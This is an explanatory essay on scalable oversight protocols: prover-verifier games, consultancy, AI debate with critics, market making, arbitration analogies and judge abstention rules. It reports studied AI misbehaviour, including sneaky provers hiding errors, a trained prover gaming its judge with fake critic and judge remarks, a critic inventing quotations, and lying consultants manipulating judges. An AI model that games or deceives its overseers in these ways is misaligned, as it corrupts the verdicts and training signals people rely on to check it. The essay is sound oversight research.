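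The verifier must also commit before the question arrives. For a single known question whose answer is yes, the best rule is to say yes without checking. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play, and only the two that meet both conditions guarantee that every equilibrium is complete and sound. A verifier with a flawed check could always bring its loss to zero by switching to a perfect one, because the prover would then respond with valid proofs. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for helpful and sneaky provers.

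### When rejecting everything pays

The 2021 proof assumes that a perfect check exists. Suppose instead that the verifier's check passes every good proof and 10% of bad ones, and that only 5% of claims are true. A verifier who follows the check is right 90.5% of the time, but one who rejects everything is right 95% of the time. A verifier rewarded only for accuracy will therefore commit to rejecting everything, even when it moves first. But passing the check still raises the probability that a claim is true from 5% to 34%. A verifier who reports probabilities can convey that increase, even though its best yes-or-no verdict is still no.

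Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that the 2021 result no longer holds when they relax the restrictions on the players. An equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system, which they define as one whose error rates on true and on false claims add up to less than 1. To fix this, they score the verifier on its worst error rate for any true claim plus its worst for any false claim. Rejecting everything then scores 1, the same as tossing a coin, while the imperfect check above scores 0.1 however rare true claims are. But developers can't easily measure the worst error rate over every possible claim.

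Training can also push a verifier towards rejecting everything, even when true and false claims are equally common. Hammond and Adam-Day had GPT-4o-mini judge whether Python programs met their specifications, after planting a subtle bug in half of them. They fine-tuned the verifier only on cases it had judged correctly. Suppose a cautious verifier accepts 30 of 100 good programs and 5 of 100 buggy ones. It makes 125 correct judgements, 95 of which are rejections, so 76% of its training examples are rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day saw low acceptance rates fall further in this way, both when the verifier worked alone and when it judged debates. Replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true verdicts greatly reduced the problem and improved worst-case performance in every protocol, but developers can do this only if they know the true verdicts.

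Kirchner and colleagues' verifier is not rewarded for giving every solution the same low score, because it learns by comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. This training also means that its scores only rank solutions, so an overseer who needs a yes or no still has to choose a cut-off.

### From coloured squares to school mathematics

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Anil and colleagues tested the blue-plus verifier by fixing its behaviour and then training the prover further, or by searching directly for the most convincing message. In the best of four runs, the verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted everything. (The tables call these figures precision, but the captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected.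 Only specificity can be zero for a verifier who accepts every true claim.)

They also tried to stop the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training. They first taught the prover to solve the task, so that its initial messages would carry some information, and in some runs they updated the verifier several times for each prover update.

Kirchner and colleagues found that a model they trained only for correct answers wrote solutions that people struggled to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, and the helpful prover solved more problems than the original. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

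The verifier also became harder to fool. When it had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier ten times smaller remained vulnerable until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover gained no robustness, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

People may not have gained the same protection as the verifier. In a pilot, ten people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot had design flaws, but the decline makes sense. As the verifier gets better at rejecting wrong solutions, the prover learns to hide its errors better, which can also make them harder for people to spot.

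### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to remove the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work. A solver trains only to get answers right. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones.

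This also changes what completeness means. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be both correct and accepted, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when its answer is correct. If the solver gets a problem wrong, a perfect verifier should reject even a perfect translation, so rejections are normal in a working system. Kim and Lee prove that equilibria of the new game, in which the verifier commits first, correspond exactly to faithful translators and to verifiers that are complete and sound.

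They tested the game on school mathematics with small models, using Llama 2 for the solver and translators and Qwen2 for the verifier. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right. The solver and translator together got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs.

These figures show that the translator copies answers reliably (99.8% of the time), but not that anyone can check its explanations. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, and accuracy over all problems doesn't measure how many of the solver's errors the verifier would reject. With a solver that is right 57% of the time, an ideal verifier would reject the other 43% of its answers. The comparison with the older method may also be unfair, since Kim and Lee note that their version of it had no room to reason before writing a proof.

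### Disbelieving a consultant

Suppose a consultant says that the library moved in 1962, and the judge thinks this is only 30% likely. If the question lists 1962 and 1971 as the only two answers, the other 70% goes to 1971, and the judge adopts that date. If the question is open, the 70% covers every other year and the possibility that the library never moved, so rejecting 1962 doesn't give the judge another answer to adopt.

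The consultant's incentives depend on whether it chooses the answer it defends. In assigned consultancy, the answer is assigned, so training can't reward the consultant for choosing the true one. The consultant gets more reward for being more convincing, and it spends half its training defending wrong answers. In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer and does best with whichever one the judge is more likely to believe. It has a reason to be honest only as far as the judge finds true answers easier to believe than false ones.

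Most experiments measure how often the judge is right, which can hide whether the consultant has a reason to tell the truth. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything an open consultant says will usually be right, because current models mostly tell the truth. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. But such a judge gives the consultant no reason to keep choosing correct answers.

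One proposal is to measure how much higher an AI scores when it argues for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives 80% to a truthful consultant's answer and 60% to a liar's, the difference in logarithmic scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The percentages needn't add up to 100 because they come from separate conversations. If the judge also sides with each consultant that often, it is right 60% of the time in assigned consultancy, where half the consultants lie, and 76% of the time with an open consultant who tells the truth in nine cases out of ten. The judge looks much better in the open version, although the scores for lying and telling the truth haven't changed.

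Even if the judge believes the truth more often than lies on average, lying can still work better on some questions. Averages of 80% for the truth and 60% for a lie might come from a judge who believes the truth 90% of the time and a lie 55% of the time on four fifths of questions, but 40% and 80% of the time on the rest. A consultant that has learned the judge's habits will then lie on that remaining fifth. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases as well as the average.

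Their own test used 100 school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 argued. The results use squared errors instead of logarithms. By their formula, this makes the score difference twice the gap between the judge's belief in a truthful AI's answer and its belief in a lying AI's answer.

| Protocol | Score difference | Gap in the judge's belief |
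|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 14 to 18 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 61 points |
| No argument at all | 1.235 | 62 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 68 to 71 points |

The judge was much worse at telling truth from lies after questioning a consultant than after reading a single argument or none. Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. They call the experiment small and demonstrative. The models lied because they were instructed to, so the figures may not carry over to models that learn to lie from rewards.

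On open questions, the consultant may not know the answer. If an accepted answer earns 1, while a rejected answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, the consultant loses nothing by bluffing. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of bluffs and 80% of answers the consultant knows. A reward of 0.7 for admitting ignorance would then make admitting it better than bluffing but worse than giving a known answer. Designers can set this reward freely because there is no opponent whose reward must sum with the consultant's to a constant. But if the judge accepts bluffs as readily as well-founded answers, no reward for admitting ignorance can discourage bluffs without also discouraging well-founded answers.

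### Giving the rejection a winner

Adding a critic gives someone a reason to expose a bluff. Alice gives an answer, Bob criticises it, and Bob wins if the judge finds it wrong. One of them wins whatever the judge decides, so their rewards always add up to 1 and designers don't have to choose a separate reward for rejection. Bob can also win without giving his own answer. If Alice says the library moved in 1962 but it moved in 1967, Bob only has to show that 1962 is wrong.

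However, Bob also gains when the judge rejects a correct answer. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct answers when Bob confirms them and 20% when he raises a false objection. Bob earns 0.05 on average by confirming and 0.2 by objecting, so he always objects. The judge then learns nothing from the fact that Bob objected and has to assess the objection itself.

Designers could penalize false objections without changing the players' total score. Suppose 0.5 points move from Bob to Alice whenever he objects and the judge accepts her answer anyway. A false objection then earns him 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so he does better to confirm. If a sound objection to a wrong answer raises the chance of rejection from 40% to 80%, it earns him 0.7 and silence earns 0.4, so he still objects. But the penalty would also discourage useful doubts. If Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice is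 wrong, he scores 0.085 less on average by objecting than by staying silent.

### Training a proposer against a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a large training experiment with a version of this game that had no such stake. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. Alice started slightly below that and soon passed it.

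The researchers compared four debate runs with three runs in which the same judge assessed Alice without a critic. They knew the correct answers but used them in these seven runs only to measure progress. Another run rewarded Alice directly for correct answers, to give an approximate ceiling on performance.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
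| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to exploit the judge. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, that correlation held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more valuable than the two extra points alone would make it.

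Part of the delay may simply be due to slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. This could postpone exploitation as well as progress, although it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write remarks as if from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions included such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the typing orders possible afterwards. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive before any more typing and answered 128. The correct total is 704, because letter 9 could also arrive later, or the secretary could already have typed it. Her solution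 included a pretend Bob who "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it. Over training, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Bob behaved much as you would expect from his reward. In most runs, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions and attack only errors that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end. Instructions to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. He learned to point out real gaps in her reasoning, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but even two votes earned him a reward of 0.25.

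False objections did more harm when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Even so, the judge stayed reliable for longer with Bob than without him. Letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy further, close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent 2026 study by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with unfounded criticism.

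In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong but convincing answers. Her accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak with training, perhaps because solving the problems was the easier way to win. A deceptive Bob was harder to correct, and with the weakened judge he kept inventing errors throughout training. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

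Two smaller experiments bear more directly on rejection. In preliminary debates that permitted draws, training went no better than it did without a critic. Kenton and colleagues mention this only in passing and don't explain how they rewarded a draw, so the result is weak evidence about whether a judge should be able to abstain. In the other experiment, the judge saw two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and had to pick the better one. The solution it picked earned a reward of 1, and the other earned 0. Alice learned to exploit this forced choice faster than she learned to exploit a judge who assessed one solution at a time. The judge was choosing partly on grounds other than correctness, and when both solutions were wrong, one of them still earned the full reward.

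The researchers also used the correct answers to train Bob to say whether solutions from a fixed Alice were right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

The judge has to rule on Alice's final answer, which is sometimes correct even when her reasoning is flawed. So after Bob exposes a flaw, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself to know whether to reject her answer, and this judge could solve only two thirds of the problems.

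## Letting the judge give its own answer

A judge who has to solve a problem before it can reject Alice's answer ends up with its own answer, which it might as well report to the overseer. When both sides are wrong, the judge can replace their answers with the right one only by giving its own. But if the judge can give any answer, each AI tries to steer the judge's belief, rather than to look better than its opponent as it would under a forced choice. The designers also have to decide who earns the reward if the judge gives an answer neither side proposed.

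### Ten digits or two

The handwritten-digit experiment from 2018 includes both kinds of judge. Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen inked pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. Two players see the whole image and take turns revealing one inked pixel at a time, for a total of four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but a dishonest player can pick ones that make a 4 look like a 9. The researchers used a search program instead of trained players. It tried 10,000 continuations for every move and could consult the judge freely, which approximates perfect play.

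When the liar has to name a false digit in advance, the judge only picks whichever of that digit and the true one looks more likely. Otherwise the judge picks the most likely of all ten digits, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The table shows how often the judge gets the digit right, averaged over who goes first.

| Set-up | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, judge picks from ten digits | 48.2% | 59.4% |
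| Debate, judge picks from ten digits, liar uncommitted | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, judge picks from two digits, liar committed | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Between the last two rows, the judge's options are reduced and the liar has to commit to a digit. Irving and colleagues attribute the improvement to the commitment. An uncommitted liar can start by hinting at a 9 and switch to an 8 if the honest player's pixels rule out the 9. But the switch only works if the judge can answer 8. The researchers didn't test a committed liar with a ten-digit judge, so their results can't separate the two effects.

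Part of the effect arises because the judge scores every digit. If the true digit scores highest of all ten, it also outscores the one the liar named, so for the same set of pixels, a judge limited to the two named digits is right at least as often as a judge who picks from ten. This depends on one of the two digits being correct. If both players had named false digits, the two-digit judge would always be wrong, while the ten-digit judge might still recognise the true one.

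The reward rule also hurt the honest player. Because the liar won whenever the judge made any mistake, the honest player had to defend against nine false digits at once. With four pixels and the honest player going first, the judge was right only 51.0% of the time, barely better than with random pixels. Making the liar commit to one false digit per game raised this to 83.8%, even though the researchers played a game for every false digit on each image and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies worked.

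Designers could keep the commitment and still let the judge answer freely. They would reward the players by comparing the two named digits, but use the judge's favourite among all ten as the verdict. The liar would gain nothing by steering the judge to a third digit. On these images one player is always right, so the verdict would still be less accurate than the two-digit one. The option would help only on questions where both players can be wrong.

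### An estimate instead of a choice

When the answer is a number, the judge's own figure can fall between the two offered. Kovařík and Carey analyse this case in a model they call *feature debate*. The world consists of many facts, or features, and the answer is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The debaters know every feature, while the judge knows only how likely each combination is. Both debaters state an answer at the same time, then take turns revealing one true feature each, up to a fixed number. The judge then calculates a *posterior mean*, the average of the quantity across all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely each world is.

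If x is this estimate, a is Alice's answer and b is Bob's, then Alice's reward is |x − b| − |x − a| and Bob's is the negative of that, so each gains by being closer to x than the other. The overseer, acting as judge, already has its own answer, x, but by default uses it only to choose whichever of a and b is closer. Adopting x instead would change the verdict without changing either reward.

Suppose a report made four forecasts and three came true, so the right answer to "what share came true?" is 0.75. Each debater can open the file on one forecast, and the judge gives each unopened file a 50% chance of recording a success. The debater with the higher answer opens a success and the other opens the failure. The judge's estimate is then (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5, whoever goes first.

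A debater who tells the truth loses this game. If Alice truthfully answers 0.75 and Bob answers 0.5, she earns 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The best answer is 0.5, because the judge will end up there. The two verdict rules can differ only when the debaters make mistakes.

| Answers and arguments | Judge's estimate | Error of the closer answer | Error of the judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer 0.5 and argue opposite sides | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
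| 0.1 and 0.2, argued well | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.75, argued well | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.6, but the lower side opens a success by mistake | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |

Using the judge's estimate protects the overseer from two bad answers in the second row, but in the third it means discarding a better answer than the judge could work out. Which case is more common depends on whether weak debaters tend to know more than they can show.

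If both debaters answer 0.5, as in the first row, each earns zero whatever the judge concludes, so neither has a reason to choose a file carefully. Both might open successes, which would bring the judge's estimate to 0.75. That would be lucky here, but if only two forecasts had come true, it would replace the debaters' correct 0.5 with 0.75. An overseer who adopts the estimate is then relying on arguments that neither debater had a reason to make well.

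Giving the debaters more turns would help more than changing the verdict. Kovařík and Carey prove that perfect play leads to the right answer if each debater can reveal as many features as the question depends on, since either one can then show the judge all of those features. If each debater could reveal four files, answering 0.75 would be the best strategy.

In other debates, the result depends on who speaks last. Suppose a plant has three backup pumps, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and the question is whether an odd number failed. All three failed, so the right answer is 1 (yes). Each debater reveals one fact, about a pump or about something irrelevant. The judge gives "odd" a probability of 24% after hearing of no failures, 82% after hearing of one and 10% after hearing of two. If the debater with the higher answer speaks last, that debater can always leave the judge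 at 82%. If the debater with the lower answer speaks last, the other debater does best by revealing something irrelevant, which leaves the judge at 24%.

Kovařík and Carey show that when chance decides the order, every answer between 0.24 and 0.82 is optimal. Suppose the true value is 1 and the debaters answer 0.4 and 0.7. When the estimate is 0.82, the overseer adopts 0.7 under the default rule and misses by 0.30, while the estimate itself misses by 0.18. When the estimate is 0.24, the overseer adopts 0.4 and misses by 0.60, while the estimate misses by 0.76. The average errors are 0.45 under the default rule and 0.47 for the estimate, so neither rule is much better. The estimate always lands at one end of the range, so if the true value were 0.5, it would miss by 0.26 or 0.32, while the debaters' answers would miss by only 0.1 or 0.2.

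### Predicting what the judge will come to believe

A debater in this model still has to defend a figure. Evan Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* (2020) does without fixed positions. It uses two models and a human:

1. A predictor says how likely the human is to give each possible answer at the end of the process.
2. An adversary writes an argument intended to move the human's view as far as possible from that prediction.
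3. The predictor takes the argument into account and predicts again. The models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.

Developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions. On an open question, its prediction covers every text the human might write, so "it never moved" is a possible answer even if nobody listed it.

The name comes from an analogy with betting markets. Suppose a share pays $1 if the human finally says yes, and the predictor prices it at 60 cents. An adversary with an argument that would raise the chance of yes to 90% can buy shares for 60 cents that will be worth 90, a 50% profit. An argument that would lower the chance to 30% would bring a 75% profit, because "no" shares cost 40 cents and would be worth 70. If the price is stable, no remaining argument would move the human much.

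In the example of the library that moved in 1967, Alice and Bob would each damage their own case by producing a paper that gives the real date. The adversary is not defending a date and is rewarded most for showing whatever surprises the human most. If the predictor expects 1962 or 1971, the adversary does best by showing the paper that gives 1967. Hubinger argues that debate exposes the human only to the two most convincing positions, whereas this process should account for all potentially convincing ones.

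However, a belief can be stable without being true. If a false argument persuades the human and no reply would change their mind, the predictor learns to give the false answer. Hubinger accepts that the proposal shares this weakness with debate. One suggested defence is to let the adversary question earlier snapshots of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it can be rewarded for exposing its past lies.

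The adversary must also care only about the immediate effect of each argument. Suppose honest evidence would move the human from 50% to 90%, for a reward of 0.4. An adversary that plans ahead could first mislead the human down to 10% and then bring them up to 90%, earning 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 if the predictor doesn't anticipate this. It could also release its evidence a little at a time. Hubinger thinks developers could check for such planning, because it should be easier to detect whether a model plans beyond the current step than how far ahead it plans.

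A commenter under the post raised a more basic objection, that the human has to reach the right answer from the arguments they have read, while a debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments. In the debate about eight numbers, the judge could accept Alice's 46 because Bob had chosen not to attack it. The adversary has no opponent, so the lack of an attack would not be evidence for a claim, and the human would need to see all seven additions.

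Hubinger later changed the design so that the adversary can cite the predictor's answers to other questions. If those answers give 46 for the first half of the list and 45 for the second, the human only has to add the two numbers. But the predictor's answers might support each other in a circle, with 2 + 4 = 7 justified by 7 − 4 = 2 and vice versa. In arithmetic, the human can prevent this by requiring every step to lead to a shorter sum, but most questions have no such obvious order from harder to easier.

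There is little evidence about how well this works. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project, Holmes got openly available language models to play the roles but had not yet implemented any training. Holmes says the project doesn't evaluate how effective the method is. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has language models act as traders who update a shared probability as they add evidence. It treats the final price as the models' collective belief, but that belief is only as reliable as the arguments and knowledge behind it.

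### How arbitrators use the same freedom

Economists have studied both kinds of verdict for decades in disputes over pay. In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator sets whatever award seems fair, which, as Bloom notes, doesn't have to be a compromise. In *final-offer arbitration*, each party submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Final-offer arbitration has been used in major league baseball since the 1970s and in some American medical billing disputes since 2022, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024).

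Carl Stevens proposed the final-offer rule in 1966 because arbitrators who could set their own award often seemed to split the difference. Gibbons (1988), in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, explains that an arbitrator committed to splitting the difference would attract the most extreme offers possible. A union would gain half a point for every extra point it asked for. Under the final-offer rule, the arbitrator has to choose one side's offer, so an extreme demand may lose.

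Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the two sides' offers still don't converge. The arbitrator has an ideal award in mind and picks the offer closer to it, but the parties can only estimate that ideal. A more aggressive offer gains a party more if it is chosen but is less likely to be chosen. Suppose both sides believe the arbitrator's ideal pay rise follows a bell curve centred on about 8%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At equilibrium, the employer offers 5.5% and the union asks for 10.5%, and each wins half the time. If the union asked for 11.5%, its chance of winning would fall to about 40% and the average award would fall from 8% to 7.9%. More uncertainty about the arbitrator pushes the offers further apart. A party that dislikes risk makes a more moderate offer and wins more often.

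*Compulsory Arbitration, Arbitral Risk and Negotiated Settlements* (Crawford, 1982) showed that, under very general conditions, both rules have the same effect on negotiated settlements if the parties know exactly what the arbitrator thinks. Neither side would accept a settlement worse than the award it could get by holding out.

New Jersey ran something close to a field test. Towns and police unions that couldn't agree on pay went to conventional arbitration if both wanted it and final-offer arbitration otherwise, with arbitrators drawn from the same panel. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) compares the awards. In 1980, arbitrators who could choose freely gave average rises of 8.3%. In the final-offer cases, towns offered 5.7% on average and unions asked for 8.5%, and the unions won 73% of the time. The arbitrators' choices in these cases also imply an average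 ideal rise of 8.3%, so the unions won so often because they asked for little, not because the arbitrators were biased. Given the spread of the free awards that year, Farber's formula predicts offers of about 5.6% and 10.9% from risk-neutral parties. The towns therefore behaved roughly as predicted, while the unions were far more cautious.

The arbitrators' own views thus seem to have been much the same under both rules. Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, found the same when practising arbitrators decided 25 hypothetical cases under each rule. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, report that arbitrators who can set their own award give more weight to the facts and less to the offers when the offers are far apart, rather than simply splitting the difference. The parties can still influence the award by exaggerating, but the more they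 exaggerate, the less it helps.

### When only the parties know the truth

Farber's arbitrator already knows what would be fair, whereas the judge in an AI debate is usually trying to learn something the debaters know. *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) models an arbitrator who is more like that judge. One party owes the other a sum that both know and the arbitrator doesn't. Either party can misstate the sum, at a cost that grows with the square of the distortion. The arbitrator wants to be accurate, and under the conventional rule may award any sum between the two claims.

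Suppose the true debt is $10,000 and the creditor can exaggerate four times as cheaply as the debtor. With costs on a suitable scale, the model gives these results:

| | Arbitrator sets the award | Arbitrator must pick a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Creditor's claim | $10,333 | $10,200 |
| Debtor's claim | $9,833 | $9,800 |
| Award | $10,000 | $10,200 or $9,800 |
| Total cost of exaggerating | $111 | $100 |

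The forced choice narrows the gap between the claims and saves $11 in wasted effort, but the award is always wrong by $200. The arbitrator works out the true sum from the claims but has to award one of the claims instead. If exaggerating cost both parties the same, each would make the same claim under either rule, and the forced choice would only add error.

This is the strongest theoretical case for letting the judge give its own answer, but it relies on an arbitrator who knows exactly how each party will distort the truth and can correct for it. A person judging two AIs doesn't know how good each is at making a falsehood look plausible. The model also assumes that the parties distort the truth in opposite directions, so that it always lies between their claims, but two debaters can easily be wrong in the same direction.

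Laboratory studies have mostly measured how often bargaining fails, which is what Stevens hoped to reduce. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) gave both kinds of arbitrator the same distribution of fair awards and found at least as many disputes under the final-offer rule. Dorobiala and colleagues found that the dispute rate under that rule depended on whether the parties bargained before or after submitting their offers. Their study covered 1,530 negotiations between pairs of students, one of whom had better information. Under the conventional rule, 41% of negotiations went to arbitration. Under the final-offer rule, 56% did when the parties bargained before submitting their offers, and 37% did when they bargained afterwards, knowing both offers. The difference between 41% and 37% was not statistically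 significant.

We can learn little about debate from these dispute rates, because two AIs can't make an answer correct by agreeing on it. An employer and a union can make 8% the right wage by accepting it, since neither side's offer is usually true or false, and a compromise can be the best award available. Alice and Bob are arguing about a fact. The midpoint between 1962 and 1971 happens to be close to 1967, but if the library had moved in 1950, a compromise would be no better than a guess. If one side answered "1971" and the other "it never moved", there would be no midpoint to choose.

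Debaters also have different incentives from parties in arbitration. A union is paid the award, so it asks for more than it expects the arbitrator to think fair. A debater rewarded only for winning wants to be closer to the judge's view than its opponent is. If the judge picks the closer of two figures, both debaters will move towards the middle of what they expect the judge to believe. Debate designers therefore have less reason to worry about exaggerated answers than about answers chosen to match the judge's opinion.

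### What can a weaker judge add?

The obvious objection to letting the judge give its own answer is that the overseer set up the debate because the judge couldn't answer the question alone. In the holiday debate, perfect play leads to the best destination even if the judge has never heard of it, because the judge only has to compare the two destinations the debaters propose. A judge who had to name a destination would be limited to places it already knew or heard about in the debate.

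Training makes this limit more serious. If debaters are rewarded for being closer to the judge's own answer, they learn to predict that answer, as the debaters in the forecast example learned to say 0.5 when the truth was 0.75. A forced choice doesn't prevent this by itself, because the judge in that example was already choosing between two answers. The judge has to compare the answers on their merits instead of working out its own answer and picking the closer one.

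A judge that gives its own answer can draw on the debate. It has heard evidence that it couldn't have found itself, and the two sides' attacks on each other can reveal an answer that neither side argued for. Suppose Alice argues that a library moved in 1962, and Bob argues that it moved in 1971. Bob refutes 1962 with a letter from 1966 addressed to the old building, and Alice refutes 1971 with a photograph from 1968 of the library in its new one. The judge, who has never seen the archive, can now conclude that the library moved between 1966 and 1968.

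How much this helps depends on how often both sides are wrong. In the visual puzzles, both answers were wrong 16% of the time. If the judge finds the right answer in a quarter of those cases, its accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. But if it also overrules a right answer that it would otherwise have chosen in 5% of the remaining cases, it loses 4.2 points, so its overall accuracy falls slightly. If both answers were wrong 39.5% of the time, the judge would gain 9.9 points and lose 3.0. A success rate of one in four may be optimistic, because a weaker judge will usually fail on puzzles that two strong models get wrong. At one in ten, the judge would gain only 1.6 points in the first case and 4.0 in the second.

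Overseers can reduce the losses by letting the judge give its own answer only after both sides' answers have failed, and only if the judge can point to statements in the debate that support its answer. The judge could then rely on the letter and the photograph, but not on a hunch about 1967. The rule would also have stopped the judge from overruling Alice's correct answer of 91 in the debate about eight numbers, because Bob had found nothing wrong with it.

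Even when the judge's own answer is well supported, nobody has had a chance to attack it, whereas the debaters could attack each other's answers. For example, the letter might really date from 1963, in which case the library could have moved well before 1966. Alice had no reason to point this out, because a letter sent to the old building in 1963 would still refute 1962. The overseer could therefore put the judge's answer to the same two AIs in a further round and reward whichever finds a flaw in it.

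## Human judges: does their doubt fall in the right places?

Letting judges reject both sides helps if they decline the questions they would have got wrong. If they mostly decline questions they would have got right, the overseer loses correct verdicts and keeps wrong ones. Most experiments with human judges did not let them decline, but many asked how sure they were, so we can work out what would have happened if judges had declined when their confidence was low.

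### When abstaining pays

Statisticians have a standard rule for when to abstain, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for a wrong one and c for an abstention. A judge whose credence in the best answer is p expects a penalty of 1 − p for deciding and c for abstaining, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 1 − c.

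Suppose a town wants to engrave the date of its library's move on a plaque. Replacing a wrong plaque would cost £1,000, and a historian would settle the date for £100. Then c is 0.1, and the judge should name a date only if at least 90% sure. If the historian charged £500 or more, c would be at least 0.5. A judge who knows that one of two dates is right would then never abstain, because the likelier date is always at least 50% likely. But if each date has a 40% chance of being right and there is a 20% chance that both are wrong, abstaining is better whenever c is below 0.6.

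The rule depends on the judge's real chance of being right, so reported credences have to be calibrated, at least near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that it only matters whether this chance is above or below 1 − c. With c at 0.1, the threshold is 90%, so a judge who says 99% and is right 92% of the time does no harm, but one who says 95% and is right 80% of the time keeps deciding when abstaining would be better.

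*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with neural networks. An overseer can estimate them for a human judge from past verdicts. If a judge's "95%" has turned out right 80% of the time, the overseer can read it as 80%. This works as long as the new questions resemble the old ones and confident verdicts really are more accurate than hesitant ones. If a judge is equally accurate at every level of confidence, no confidence threshold will separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

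### Low stakes and high stakes

Chow's rule shows why abstention matters less in low-stakes uses, as the Anthropic team argued in its reply. Suppose the verdicts are used only as training rewards, and rewarding a wrong answer does as much harm as rewarding a right one does good. Giving no reward is then halfway between the two, so c is 0.5 and a judge facing one right and one wrong answer should always decide. Over 1,000 debates, calibrated judges who are 60% sure will reward about 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Those rewards still push the model towards the truth, which abstaining would not do.

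This argument assumes that the 400 mistakes have little in common. If they all come from judges trusting whichever side sounds more technical, the debaters learn to sound technical, and more debates only reinforce this.

An overseer who acts on every verdict needs much more from the judge. Suppose the question is whether a change to a hospital's dosing software is safe, and a wrong approval would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay for further checks. Then c is 0.001, and the judge should approve the change only if at least 99.9% sure. It would be hard to show that anyone is justified in being that sure. Even 3,000 verdicts in a row at that level of certainty, all correct, would only just establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

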